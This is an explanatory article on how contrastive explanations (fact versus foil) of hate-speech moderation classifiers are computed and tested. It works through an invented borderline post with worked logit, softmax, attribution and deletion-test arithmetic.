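# How reliable are contrastive explanations of content moderation classifiers on borderline posts?

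## What makes a moderation decision borderline, and what would count as a reason for it?

A content moderation classifier is a program that assigns a label to a post, such as "hate speech" or "offensive language". The platform uses the label to decide whether to remove the post, put a warning on it, send it to a human moderator or leave it alone. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the classifier chose one label rather than another. These explanations would be most useful when two labels both nearly fit, because that is when a post's author has the most reason to appeal the decision and a moderator has the most reason to doubt it. No published experiment seems to have tested contrastive explanations on such posts specifically, so most of the evidence comes from related research on hate speech classifiers and on explanation methods for other kinds of text.

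### How a classifier gets from a post to a decision

A classifier might have to label the invented post "these newcomers are parasites" as hate, offensive or neither. It first splits the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. In classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a stack of layers then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding words. The classifier in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) condenses a whole post in this way to 768 numbers. In its simplest version, a last layer turns those numbers into one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The example post might get logits of 2.9 for hate, 2.8 for offensive and −0.4 for neither.

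Logits can take any value. To get probabilities that add up to one, the classifier applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(label) = e^(logit of that label) / (sum of e^(logit) over all labels)

For "hate", this gives 18.17 / (18.17 + 16.44 + 0.67), or about 0.515. "Offensive" gets 0.466 and "neither" gets 0.019. The classifier picks the most probable label, so the decision is "hate".

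The margin is the logit of the chosen label minus the logit of the alternative, here 2.9 − 2.8 = 0.1. The decision boundary is the set of posts whose margin is exactly zero, and the example lies very close to it. Any change to the post or the model that lowers the margin by more than 0.1 reverses the decision.

A model that picks exactly one label, as this one does, is multi-class. A multi-label model decides each label separately and may apply several to one post. The Kaggle toxicity data, a common training set according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), has six such labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A language model can also assign more than one label. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a language model answers whether each tweet contains offensive language and whether it contains hate speech, and it can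 answer yes to both.

A multi-label model converts each logit on its own, with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), and compares the result with a threshold. The same logits then look quite different:

| Label | Logit | Probability, multi-class | Probability, multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.9 | 0.515 | 0.948 |
| Offensive | 2.8 | 0.466 | 0.943 |
| Neither | −0.4 | 0.019 | no separate label needed |

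At a threshold of 0.5, or a logit of zero, the post gets both labels by wide margins of 2.9 and 2.8. But a platform might delete posts automatically only when the probability of hate exceeds 0.95, or a logit of about 2.94. The post misses that threshold by 0.04. The size of the margin therefore depends on the decision rule as well as on the post and the model.

The rule also determines the consequences of the decision. If the platform deletes hate speech but only puts a warning on offensive language, the multi-class margin of 0.1 separates deletion from a warning. The policies behind such rules can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words of policy for Bluesky and 26,000 for Meta.

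### The line between hate speech and offensive language

The three labels in the example come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, in which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier classifiers for grouping hateful posts with merely offensive ones. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult the group's members. They did not define offensive language in comparable detail. It was the middle option, "offensive but not hate speech", and their examples were people quoting rap lyrics and teenagers using slurs against each other while playing video games.

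In the example post, "parasites" is plainly derogatory, so the decision depends on who the "newcomers" are. If the author means immigrants, the post insults people for their origin, and most policies would call that hate speech. If the author means new members of a gaming forum, or well-off tenants who have moved into a cheap neighbourhood, the post is rude about a group that few policies protect. Yin and Zubiaga tie hate speech to aspects of identity such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. "Newcomers" names none of these, though in many contexts it hints at one. The author could instead be complaining about welfare or housing policy. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that labelling gets harder when annotators must tell hostility to a group from criticism of a policy. The post's four words do not contain enough information to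 show which meaning is intended, so a classifier that sees only those words has to rely on associations from its training data.

In a 2017 experiment, Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three crowd workers labelled each of about 25,000 of these tweets, and each tweet got the label that most of its workers chose. The majority labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the workers were unanimous on only 1.3%, so at least one worker disagreed on roughly three quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech. Workers agreed more often about offensive language, which was the majority label for 76% of tweets and the unanimous label for 53%.

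The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weights for words, short phrases and a few other features. It computed a separate probability for each label and assigned the most probable one. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct, was 0.90. It did much worse on hate speech, mislabelling almost 40% of the hateful tweets as offensive or neither. It also labelled about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate.

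That 5% amounts to more tweets than the classifier correctly labelled as hateful. The released data contains 19,190 offensive tweets and 1,430 hateful ones, according to *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. Five per cent of the offensive tweets is about 960, while the classifier caught about 870 of the hateful ones. More than half of the tweets it labelled as hate speech had therefore been labelled as something else by the workers, which is consistent with the precision of 0.44 that Davidson and colleagues reported.

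Neural networks continued to confuse hate speech with offensive language. *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (2017), which used tweets with the same three kinds of label, had already found that the main difficulty was telling profanity and hate speech apart. A neural classifier in *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) confused hate with offensive language in 41% of cases on the Davidson data, and the researchers who checked some of the errors by hand also found the two hard to separate. A year later, the BERT classifier in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* labeled 63% of the hateful test tweets offensive. These models are now outdated, and their error rates don't show what current systems can do. But the definition remains in use, and *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave it to a language model almost word for word.

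### Three things that "borderline" can mean

A post can be borderline because the classifier's top scores are nearly tied, because people disagree about its label, or because it meets two overlapping definitions. Writers on moderation tend to use "borderline" for all three conditions, which often occur together but can also occur alone.

A classifier's scores can be nearly tied even when there is little doubt about the post. Davidson and colleagues looked at tweets that their classifier rated as marginally more likely to be offensive than hateful, and judged most of them to be hate speech. One was antisemitic abuse aimed at a named user, ending with a Nazi salute. Few readers would hesitate to call it hateful, and the labelling scheme did not allow a tweet to be both hateful and merely offensive. The scores were close because the tweet lacked the slurs that the classifier had learned to associate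 most strongly with hate.

People can disagree about a post even when the classifier is confident. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts from HateXplain, another collection with hate, offensive and normal labels, on which annotators had split between hate and offensive. When a BERT classifier got such a post wrong, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.710. With three labels, a probability of 0.710 leaves at most 0.290 for the runner-up, so the margin is about 0.9 or more, nine times that of the example post.

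Annotators can also disagree when there are no overlapping categories. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) describes 10,753 English tweets that five annotators each marked as offensive or not. Some tweets split the annotators three to two. In earlier tests, the F1 score was about 0.62 on those tweets, compared with 0.91 on tweets where all five agreed. Disagreement among people therefore does predict mistakes by the model, but the model can make a mistake without being close to a tie between the two labels.

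Finally, overlap between categories can be harmless. Yin and Zubiaga treat hate speech as a subset of offensive language, so a post that combines a racial slur with a call to violence meets both definitions. Every annotator may agree on this, and a multi-label model may give both labels very high scores. The overlap causes a problem only if someone requires a single label.

The example post has a small margin by construction. Annotators would probably disagree about it, though this is a guess, and whether its categories overlap depends on the policy. How much an explanation can help depends on why the post is difficult. A good explanation could reveal that the classifier scored two labels almost equally because it lacked vocabulary, but an account of how the classifier works will not settle a disagreement among people about where hatred begins.

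### Why this label rather than that one?

The most common way to explain a classifier's decision is attribution, which scores each word by how much it raised or lowered a chosen output of the model. If that output is the logit for hate, "parasites" might well score highest in the example post. That would be a reason in some sense, but "parasites" may have raised the logit for offensive just as much, in which case it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

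The philosopher Peter Lipton addressed the general form of this problem in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), which starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. Every event has many causes, but only some of them explain it to a given person. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that this is because people who seem to ask about the same event are often asking different questions, of the form "Why this rather than that?". A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than another country that had the same drought. India's failure to store food might explain that. Lipton introduced the terms "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the alternative. For the example post, the label "hate" is the fact, and the foil can be "offensive" or "neither".

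Lipton argued that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. Explaining the fact and then observing that it excluded the foil is not enough, because the same explanation would then work for every foil, and the famine example shows that it does not. In a multi-class classifier, one label always excludes the others. Listing the words that raised the logit for hate and adding that only one label can be assigned is therefore the kind of explanation he rejected.

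On his account, fact and foil need not exclude each other. One can sensibly ask why Jane rather than Frank won a philosophy prize even if the committee sometimes awards two. But the question does presuppose that Jane won and Frank did not. In a multi-label system, that presupposition can fail. If the model applied both labels to the example post, "Why hate rather than offensive?" has no answer. A better question would be why the model applied the hate label at all, with the absence of that label as the foil.

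Lipton's account works most smoothly with two actual cases, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill, but a moderation decision concerns a single post. He remarked that people would ideally compare a case with itself as it would have been had things gone otherwise, and that they use a second case because they cannot observe this. With a classifier they come much closer, because anyone with access to it can replace "newcomers" with another word, run the program again and read the new logits. But a post usually differs from its alternatives in several ways at once, some pushing towards the fact and some towards the foil, and Lipton offered no rule for choosing among these differences.

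*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applied the ideas of fact and foil to explaining text classifiers. Several kinds of method now address the question, and their names are easy to confuse. A contrastive attribution scores each word of the post by its effect on the difference between the fact's score and the foil's, so a word that raises both equally scores zero. A discriminative attribution compares the post with a counterpart from another class, such as "these landlords are parasites", and marks the differences that account for the change of class. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the post that receives a different decision, such as "these newcomers are annoying" if the classifier calls that offensive.

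### Four tests of a usable reason

These methods always produce an output, but that output should pass four tests before it counts as a reason that a moderator or an author can use.

An explanation has to reflect what the model relied on. This property is called faithfulness, and it differs from plausibility, which is agreement with the reasons people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer finds the film interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose a classifier calls the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative texts, but the explanation highlights "disappointed". Readers will find the explanation convincing, though it conceals the real cause. The same can happen in moderation. Hateful training tweets may often have begun with "these", and a classifier could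 have learned to rely on that word. An explanation that pointed to "parasites" instead would then be wrong, but would satisfy nearly every reader. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to pursue plausibility for its own sake, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

The reason also has to answer the question the person asked. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. An author who expected a warning and got a deletion wants to know why the post was classed as hate rather than as offensive. An author who thought the post harmless has a different alternative, or foil, in mind. Most people do not state their foil, so an explanation system has to prompt them for it or guess. If the guess is wrong, the explanation may be true but will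 answer a different question.

The reason should also be stable, meaning that it holds under changes that should not matter. If adding a full stop to the example post, or replacing "these" with "those", changes the explanation from "newcomers" to "parasites" but leaves the label the same, a moderator has no good reason to prefer one explanation to the other. The policy is a better guide than the model for deciding which changes should not matter. Replacing "newcomers" with "refugees" changes who the target is, so the explanation should change too.

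Finally, a reason must be something that someone can act on. Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for explanations of text classifiers: to dispute a decision, to debug a model, and to advise a person who does not know the right answer. If the person who wrote the example post is told that "newcomers" made the difference, they could reply that it meant new members of the forum, and a moderator could check the thread. A developer could look for training posts in which the word refers to something other than migrants. Suppose instead that the explanation correctly attributes most of the margin to the word "are", and still does so after every harmless edit. The developer would learn that something is wrong with the model, but the poster would have nothing to contest, and the moderator would know no more about whether the post should stay up.

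## How is a contrastive attribution computed, and what does the choice of alternative change?

A contrastive attribution divides the margin among the words of a post. For the example post, "these newcomers are parasites", the margin is the hate logit of 2.9 minus the offensive logit of 2.8, or 0.1. Suppose an ordinary attribution method has divided each logit among the four words, so that the scores for a label add up to its logit. A word's contrastive score is then its score for the fact minus its score for the foil. The post and the word scores below are invented.

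| Word | Hate | Offensive | Neither | Hate rather than offensive | Hate rather than neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| these | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| newcomers | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| parasites | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +3.3 |

"Parasites" has the highest score for "hate", so an ordinary attribution would present it as the main reason for the label. It is also the main reason the classifier chose "hate" rather than "neither". But it raises the "offensive" logit even more than the "hate" logit, so when the foil is "offensive" it counts against the decision, and "newcomers" is the only word in favour. The main reason therefore depends on the foil, even when the post, model and label stay the same.

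*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) splits each contrastive score into the feature's effect on the fact's logit and its effect on the foil's logit, with the sign of the foil's part reversed. With "offensive" as the foil, the parts for "parasites" are +1.6 and −2.6, so the word supported both labels. A moderator who saw only the total of −1.0 might wrongly conclude that the word made the post look less hateful. With "neither" as the foil, the parts are +1.6 and +1.0, so the word raised the fact's logit and lowered the foil's.

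Visser and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, using visual features in place of words. They asked why it labelled photographs "beagle" rather than "English foxhound", a breed it often confuses with beagles. Several important features raised both logits, so their contributions partly cancelled out. More features favoured the beagle when the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often. Hate speech and offensive language may likewise have few features that tell them apart, but the experiment covered only photographs.

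Part of the margin may not come from any word. Most classifiers add a constant to each label's logit, and this constant tends to be larger for labels that were common in the training data. If the constants added 0.3 to the margin of hate over offensive and the words together subtracted 0.2, the margin would still be 0.1, but the words could not explain why the classifier chose hate.

### Scoring words with gradients or by erasing them

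The table gave word scores without showing how to compute them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts existing attribution methods to compute contrastive scores directly. It uses them to explain why GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early language models, predicted one next word instead of another. The formulas also work for a classifier, with labels in place of next words.

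One of these methods is contrastive gradient × input:

score of a word = gradient of (fact logit − foil logit) · embedding of the word

The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The gradient is a list, of the same length, of how fast the margin would rise if each of those numbers increased. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products.

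Suppose the embedding of "newcomers" had only two numbers, 0.5 and 2. If the gradient of the hate logit is (0.4, 0.5), the word's score for hate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2. If the gradient of the offensive logit is (0.6, −0.1), its score for offensive is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The gradient of the margin is the hate gradient minus the offensive gradient, (−0.2, 0.6), so the contrastive score is −0.1 + 1.2 = 1.1, as in the table.

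Contrastive erasure removes the word and runs the model again:

score of a word = (fact logit with the word − fact logit without it) − (foil logit with the word − foil logit without it)

Erasing "newcomers" might lower the hate logit from 2.9 to 1.7 and the offensive logit from 2.8 to 2.7. The word's score is then 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Without the word, the margin is −1.0, so the classifier would have chosen "offensive". Erasure measures the effect of removing a word directly, whereas gradients approximate it, but erasure takes an extra run of the model for every word. Erasure also works for outsiders who can see only a classifier's probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Here, ln(0.515 / 0.466) ≈ 0.1, which is the original margin.

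Yin and Neubig's example shows how much the foil can matter in a real model. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". The contrastive scores pointed to "dog" when the foil was "crying" and to "stop" when it was "walking".

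In practice the scores rarely add up as neatly as in the table. Suppose a classifier adds 1.0 to the hate logit only when "newcomers" and "parasites" appear together. Erasing either word removes the whole 1.0, so the full amount counts toward both words' scores. Visser and colleagues use integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. These scores do add up to the difference in margin between the two inputs, but someone has to choose the baseline. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) uses "contrast" differently, to mean comparing the classifier's internal activations with those for reference texts from other classes.

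### Isolating what separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, started from the last layer of the classifier. By then the model has condensed the post into a single list of numbers, **h**, and each label has its own list of weights, **w**. The logit of a label is **w** · **h**, so the margin is

margin = **w**(fact) · **h** − **w**(foil) · **h** = **u** · **h**, where **u** = **w**(fact) − **w**(foil)

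Whatever part of **h** is at right angles to **u** supports both labels equally. Jacovi and colleagues discard it by projecting **h** onto **u**:

projection of **h** = ((**u** · **h**) / (**u** · **u**)) × **u**

With only two numbers per list, the example post might have **h** = (2, 1), hate weights of (1.2, 0.5) and offensive weights of (1.0, 0.8). These give the earlier logits of 2.9 and 2.8. Subtracting the offensive weights from the hate weights gives **u** = (0.2, −0.3), and the projection of **h** onto **u** is about (0.15, −0.23). Applying the original weights to the projection gives logits of about 0.07 and −0.03. The margin is still 0.1, but the projection has removed almost everything that supported both labels.

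To measure a word's importance, Jacovi and colleagues replace it with a neutral placeholder and run the model again. They compare the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability, p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)), before and after. For hate and offensive, the share starts at 0.525. If masking a word removes exactly its scores in the table, masking "newcomers" lowers the share by 0.256, to 0.269. The share depends only on the margin, which the projection does not alter, so masking a word gives the same result with or without the projection. The projection is useful for studying the model's internal representation.

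The same measure can show which foil a word leads the classifier to reject in favor of hate. With "neither" as the foil, masking "newcomers" lowers hate's share only from 0.964 to 0.917, so the classifier used "newcomers" mainly to favor hate over offensive. Masking "parasites" lowers hate's share against neither by 0.296 but raises its share against offensive by 0.225.

Jacovi and colleagues found a similar split in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on a task unrelated to moderation: deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Earlier research had shown that such models tend to answer "entailment" when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. Removing the information about this overlap lowered the share of "entailment" by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction". The overlap therefore helped the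 model reject "neutral" but gave it almost no help in rejecting "contradiction". An attribution of the entailment logit alone could not have shown this difference.

### Contrasting a label with all the others

A classifier with many labels rejects many alternatives at once. Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that any explanation of its choice has to take the other labels into account, and they support this with a test. If the example classifier is changed so that "are" adds 5 to all three logits, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The contrastive scores for "are" also stay the same, but it now has the highest ordinary score for every label.

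Wang and Wang compare three ways to combine the foils. The simplest uses only the runner-up, which for the example post is "offensive". Another subtracts the average score of all the other labels. Their own method, weighted contrast, gives each of the other labels a weight that depends on its probability:

weighted score = score for the fact − sum of (weight × score) over the other labels

weight of a label = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all labels except the fact)

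In the example, "offensive" gets a weight of 0.961 and "neither" a weight of 0.039. The scores for hate are then:

| Word | Runner-up only | Equal weights | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| these | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| newcomers | +1.10 | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| are | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| parasites | −1.00 | +0.80 | −0.86 |
| Total | +0.10 | +1.70 | +0.23 |

Equal weights make "parasites" look like a reason for hate, because "neither", an unlikely label, counts as much as "offensive". Comparing only with the runner-up gives the top two labels the same explanation with the signs reversed, and it leaves out a third label even when that label is close behind.

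Wang and Wang also show that weighted contrast is what one gets by explaining the label's probability instead of its logit. When the fact's logit rises slightly, its probability rises at a rate of p(fact) × (1 − p(fact)). When the logit of another label *s* rises, the fact's probability falls at a rate of p(fact) × p(*s*). Combining these rates gives

gradient of p(fact) = p(fact) × (1 − p(fact)) × [gradient of the fact logit − sum of (weight × gradient of the logit) over the other labels]

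because the weight of *s* is p(*s*) / (1 − p(fact)). The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is positive and the same for every word, so it changes the size of the scores but not their signs or order. For the example post it is about 0.25. Gradient × input applied to the probability would give "newcomers" about +0.27 and "parasites" about −0.21.

A developer can thus produce a contrastive explanation without knowing it. The method would give "parasites" as the main reason if applied to the hate logit, but "newcomers" if applied to the probability of hate. Wang and Wang complain that researchers and popular software packages often don't specify whether they are explaining the logit or the probability. Wang and Wang ran their experiments on images. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*,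 obtained similar numerical results but found an error in the published equations for one of the experiments.

*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) gets a similar contrast without access to the classifier's internals. It builds on LIME, which creates many altered copies of an input, collects the classifier's probabilities for them, and fits a simple linear model to the probability of one label. The linear model's weights are the explanation. CLIMAX instead fits its model to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), or trains it directly as a small classifier, and it balances the altered copies so that they do not nearly all belong to one class. The gradient of the log-odds is the expression in square brackets above, so CLIMAX in effect estimates a weighted contrast by sampling. Its scores explain why the classifier chose "hate" rather than any other label, but they cannot separate "offensive" from "neither"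 as alternatives.

### Who should choose the alternative?

For a post that is close to a tie, the runner-up label is an obvious foil because the post almost received it and a program can find it automatically. Wang and Wang think people usually care about close alternatives, so they would ask why a classifier labelled a picture apple pie rather than bread pudding, but not why it didn't choose Greek salad. The runner-up may still be irrelevant to the person affected. If a platform deletes both hate speech and harassment, an author whose post it has deleted gains little from learning why the classifier chose one label over the other.

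If the author of a post thought it was harmless, the foil is "neither", but the contrastive attribution is then often close to the ordinary one. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) asked why an image classifier had labelled a dog a bull mastiff rather than each of the 999 other things it could recognize. For most foils, such as a golf ball or a minibus, the explanation was the dog's face. It became more specific only for similar breeds, and with a boxer as the foil it highlighted the snout. In the example post, "parasites" likewise comes first both in the ordinary attribution and with "neither" as the foil. The author probably already knew that calling people parasites is rude, so this explanation would tell them little new.

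A milder category is a better foil for someone who accepts that the post was rude but disputes the penalty. *Explainable and High-Performance Hate and Offensive Speech Detection* (2022) notes that platforms may want to issue stronger cautions for hate speech than for offensive speech. If a platform does so, contrasting the two labels explains the difference in treatment, and the person who wrote the example post would learn that the outcome depended on "newcomers".

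A post's author may have a different alternative, or foil, in mind from the one the explanation uses. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) points out that an unstated foil leaves a vast number of possible alternatives, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that readers may assume a different foil from the one the explanation is about. An appeal form could reduce this risk by asking authors what they expected to happen and listing the possible outcomes. But some authors will have in mind an alternative that the classifier has no class for, such as satire or criticism of housing policy. If the model has no logit for satire, a contrastive attribution cannot explain why it did not treat the post as satire.

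A platform that chooses the foil can also make its decisions look more justified. Most readers would find "parasites" a better reason for deletion than "newcomers", and the platform could get that answer by always using "neither" as the foil. Its explanations would be accurate, but authors would never learn how much the decision depended on the classifier's reading of "newcomers". A fairer default would be the label with the next milder penalty. The notice should name the foil and let the author choose another.

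Sometimes the right foil is a group of labels. If a platform deletes hate speech and leaves everything else up, the alternative to deletion is "offensive or neither". Suppose a classifier gives a post probabilities of 0.40 for hate, 0.35 for offensive and 0.25 for neither. It labels the post as hate, but the two labels that would have kept the post up have a combined probability of 0.60. A weighted contrast takes both of them into account, whereas a contrast with the runner-up doesn't show that the classifier gave hate a probability below one half.

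### When one category contains another

Asking why a post is hate speech rather than offensive makes sense only if "offensive" means offensive but not hate speech, as it does in the scheme of Davidson and colleagues. If hate speech is a kind of offensive language, as Yin and Zubiaga hold, a post that is hate speech is also offensive, so the two labels are not alternatives.

For nested categories, a contrastive attribution should ideally cancel out what makes the post offensive and leave only what also makes it hateful. In the example post, the insult fits both categories and the target distinguishes them, so "parasites" should score about zero and "newcomers" should score above zero. The +1.1 for "newcomers" fits this, but the −1.0 for "parasites" does not. Under a sensible policy, an insult would not count as evidence that a post is not hate speech. A classifier can learn to treat it that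 way if most of the insulting posts in its training data are labelled "offensive", because under softmax, raising the probability of one label lowers the combined probability of the others.

One solution is to split the decision into two steps, which requires no change to the classifier:

p(hate) = p(hate or offensive) × p(hate, given that it is one of the two) = 0.981 × 0.525 = 0.515

The classifier was almost certain that the post was at least offensive, but nearly undecided on whether it was also hateful. To explain the first judgement, one can average the hate and offensive scores, weighted by 0.525 and 0.475, and subtract the score for "neither". "Parasites" then gets about 3.1 and "newcomers" about 0.4. The contrast between hate and offensive explains the second judgement, where "newcomers" was the only word in favour of hate. The post's author would learn that the post was clearly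 offensive because of "parasites" and narrowly classed as hate speech because of "newcomers". The −1.0 would remain, and a moderator would need to know that it comes from the competition between labels.

### Classifiers that do not choose between labels

When a classifier has a single output, such as the probability that a post violates the rules, the only contrast is between violating and not violating them. Wang and Wang show that, for a simple linear model, training with one output is equivalent to training with two softmax outputs and taking the difference between them. An ordinary attribution of a single output is therefore already contrastive. But it cannot explain why a post was classified as hate speech rather than offensive, because the model does not distinguish between the two.

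A platform might still attach different penalties to different scores, for example a warning above 0.5 and deletion above 0.95. A threshold is a constant, so its gradient is zero. The word scores are therefore the same for both penalties, and only the total they must reach differs. With the scores for hate in the table, the post gets a warning and narrowly misses deletion. No word counted against deletion, but the positive scores did not add up to enough.

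Prabhushankar and colleagues nevertheless got different explanations for different points on a single scale. Their network rated the quality of a distorted photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58. When they asked why it was not 0.75, the explanation highlighted the lighthouse. When they asked why it was not 1, it also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky. The explanations may have differed because the network rates an image patch by patch. For a single score, their formula would only multiply all the gradients by the same factor, the distance to the alternative score.

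A multi-label classifier applies a label when that label's logit passes its own threshold, so it can apply both hate and harassment to the same post. An attribution for "hate rather than harassment" can still divide the difference between the two logits among the words, but neither label depends on that difference. Even if the harassment logit rose to 5, the post would still get the hate label. The attribution should instead divide up the distance between each label's logit and its threshold. Using probabilities instead of logits does not change this, because each label's probability depends only on its own logit.

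If the model applied the hate label but not the harassment label, the post's author might ask why. The answer has to explain separately why the hate logit exceeded its threshold and why the harassment logit did not. Comparing the two logits directly makes sense only if a later step forces a choice between the labels, for instance if the platform's notice can cite only one rule and always cites the one with the highest score.

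### When a language model writes the label

A language model used as a moderator reads the policy and the post, then writes a label. The prompt template in *HateCOT* (2024), for example, defines "hateful" and "non-hateful" and then gives the post. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The natural contrast is between the logit of the label it wrote and the logit of the label it could have written.

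Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this approach to study errors by small open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. The errors were in mathematics, coding, following instructions and using software tools, not in moderation. Tan and colleagues divided the difference between two token logits among the words of the prompt with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the difference back through the model one layer at a time. This difference has the same form as the margin in Jacovi and colleagues' method, with the model's vectors for the two tokens in place of the label weights.

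The fact and foil tokens first had to be identified in each failed answer. The fact was the first token at which the answer went wrong, and the foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would have led to a correct answer. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, produced a pair that met all the criteria. Finding a pair should be easier in moderation, since the policy specifies the possible labels in advance.

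The wording of the labels can affect the margin. "Hate" may be one token, while "offensive language" is at least two. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) handles longer outputs by summing the log-probabilities of all their tokens and attributing the total. Subtracting one label's total from another's gives a contrast between whole labels. Suppose a model starts its answer with "hate" 51.5% of the time and "offensive" 46.6% of the time. If it follows "offensive" with "language" only 80% of the time, because it sometimes writes "offensive content" instead, the full label has a probability of about 0.37. The log-probability margin grows from 0.1 to 0.32 only because the model has two ways to write the same verdict. A developer can avoid this by giving each label a fixed one-token code.

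The attribution also covers the policy text in the prompt. In one of Tan and colleagues' cases, the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed the model away from the error, whereas in a larger Qwen3 model it clearly did. A moderation team could use the same method to check whether the words "protected group" in its policy influenced the choice between hateful and offensive.

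Tan and colleagues excluded pairs whose logits differed by 1 or less, partly because running a model at a different numerical precision can change the difference by about 0.5, which is five times the margin of the example post.

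## Do the highlighted words match what the classifier used and what people would cite?

A correctly computed contrastive attribution can still highlight words that the classifier hardly relied on, because many methods only estimate what the classifier would do with a different text. It may also highlight words that no moderator would give as a reason. Researchers usually test whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words (faithfulness) by deleting them and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. They test whether people would cite those words (plausibility) by comparing them with a rationale, the words that a person marks as the reason for a label.

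### Deleting the highlighted words

Two deletion tests are standard. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's confidence in its label falls without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, apply both to hate speech classifiers:

comprehensiveness = p(label, given the whole post) − p(label, given the post without the highlighted words)

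sufficiency = p(label, given the whole post) − p(label, given the highlighted words alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the highlighted words are sufficient. The sufficiency score is negative if the classifier is more confident given only the highlighted words than given the whole post.

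The classifier gave the example post, "these newcomers are parasites", a probability of 0.515 for hate. If deleting a word removes exactly its scores for each label, the tests give these results:

| Highlighted word | p(hate) without it | Comprehensiveness | p(hate) from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newcomers | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.575 | −0.060 |
| parasites | 0.547 | −0.032 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

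"Newcomers", which has the highest contrastive score, does better on both tests than "parasites", which has the highest ordinary score. Deleting "parasites" even slightly increases the classifier's confidence that the post is hateful.

The results also depend on how close the post is to a tie. "Newcomers" adds 1.1 to the margin of hate over offensive, and deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence by about 0.25. If the margin had been 5 instead of 0.1, deleting an equally important word would have lowered the confidence by only about 0.01. A high score on a borderline post may therefore reflect the small margin more than the quality of the explanation. A fairer test would compare the effect of deleting the highlighted words with that of deleting words picked at random from the same post.

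Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Without "newcomers", the example becomes "these are parasites", which might be a literal description of worms. Without "parasites", it becomes "these newcomers are", which hardly anyone would post. The sufficiency test reduces the post even further, to a single noun. A classifier trained on whole posts may give such fragments almost arbitrary scores, so a fall in confidence could come from losing the word or from the unusual text that remains.

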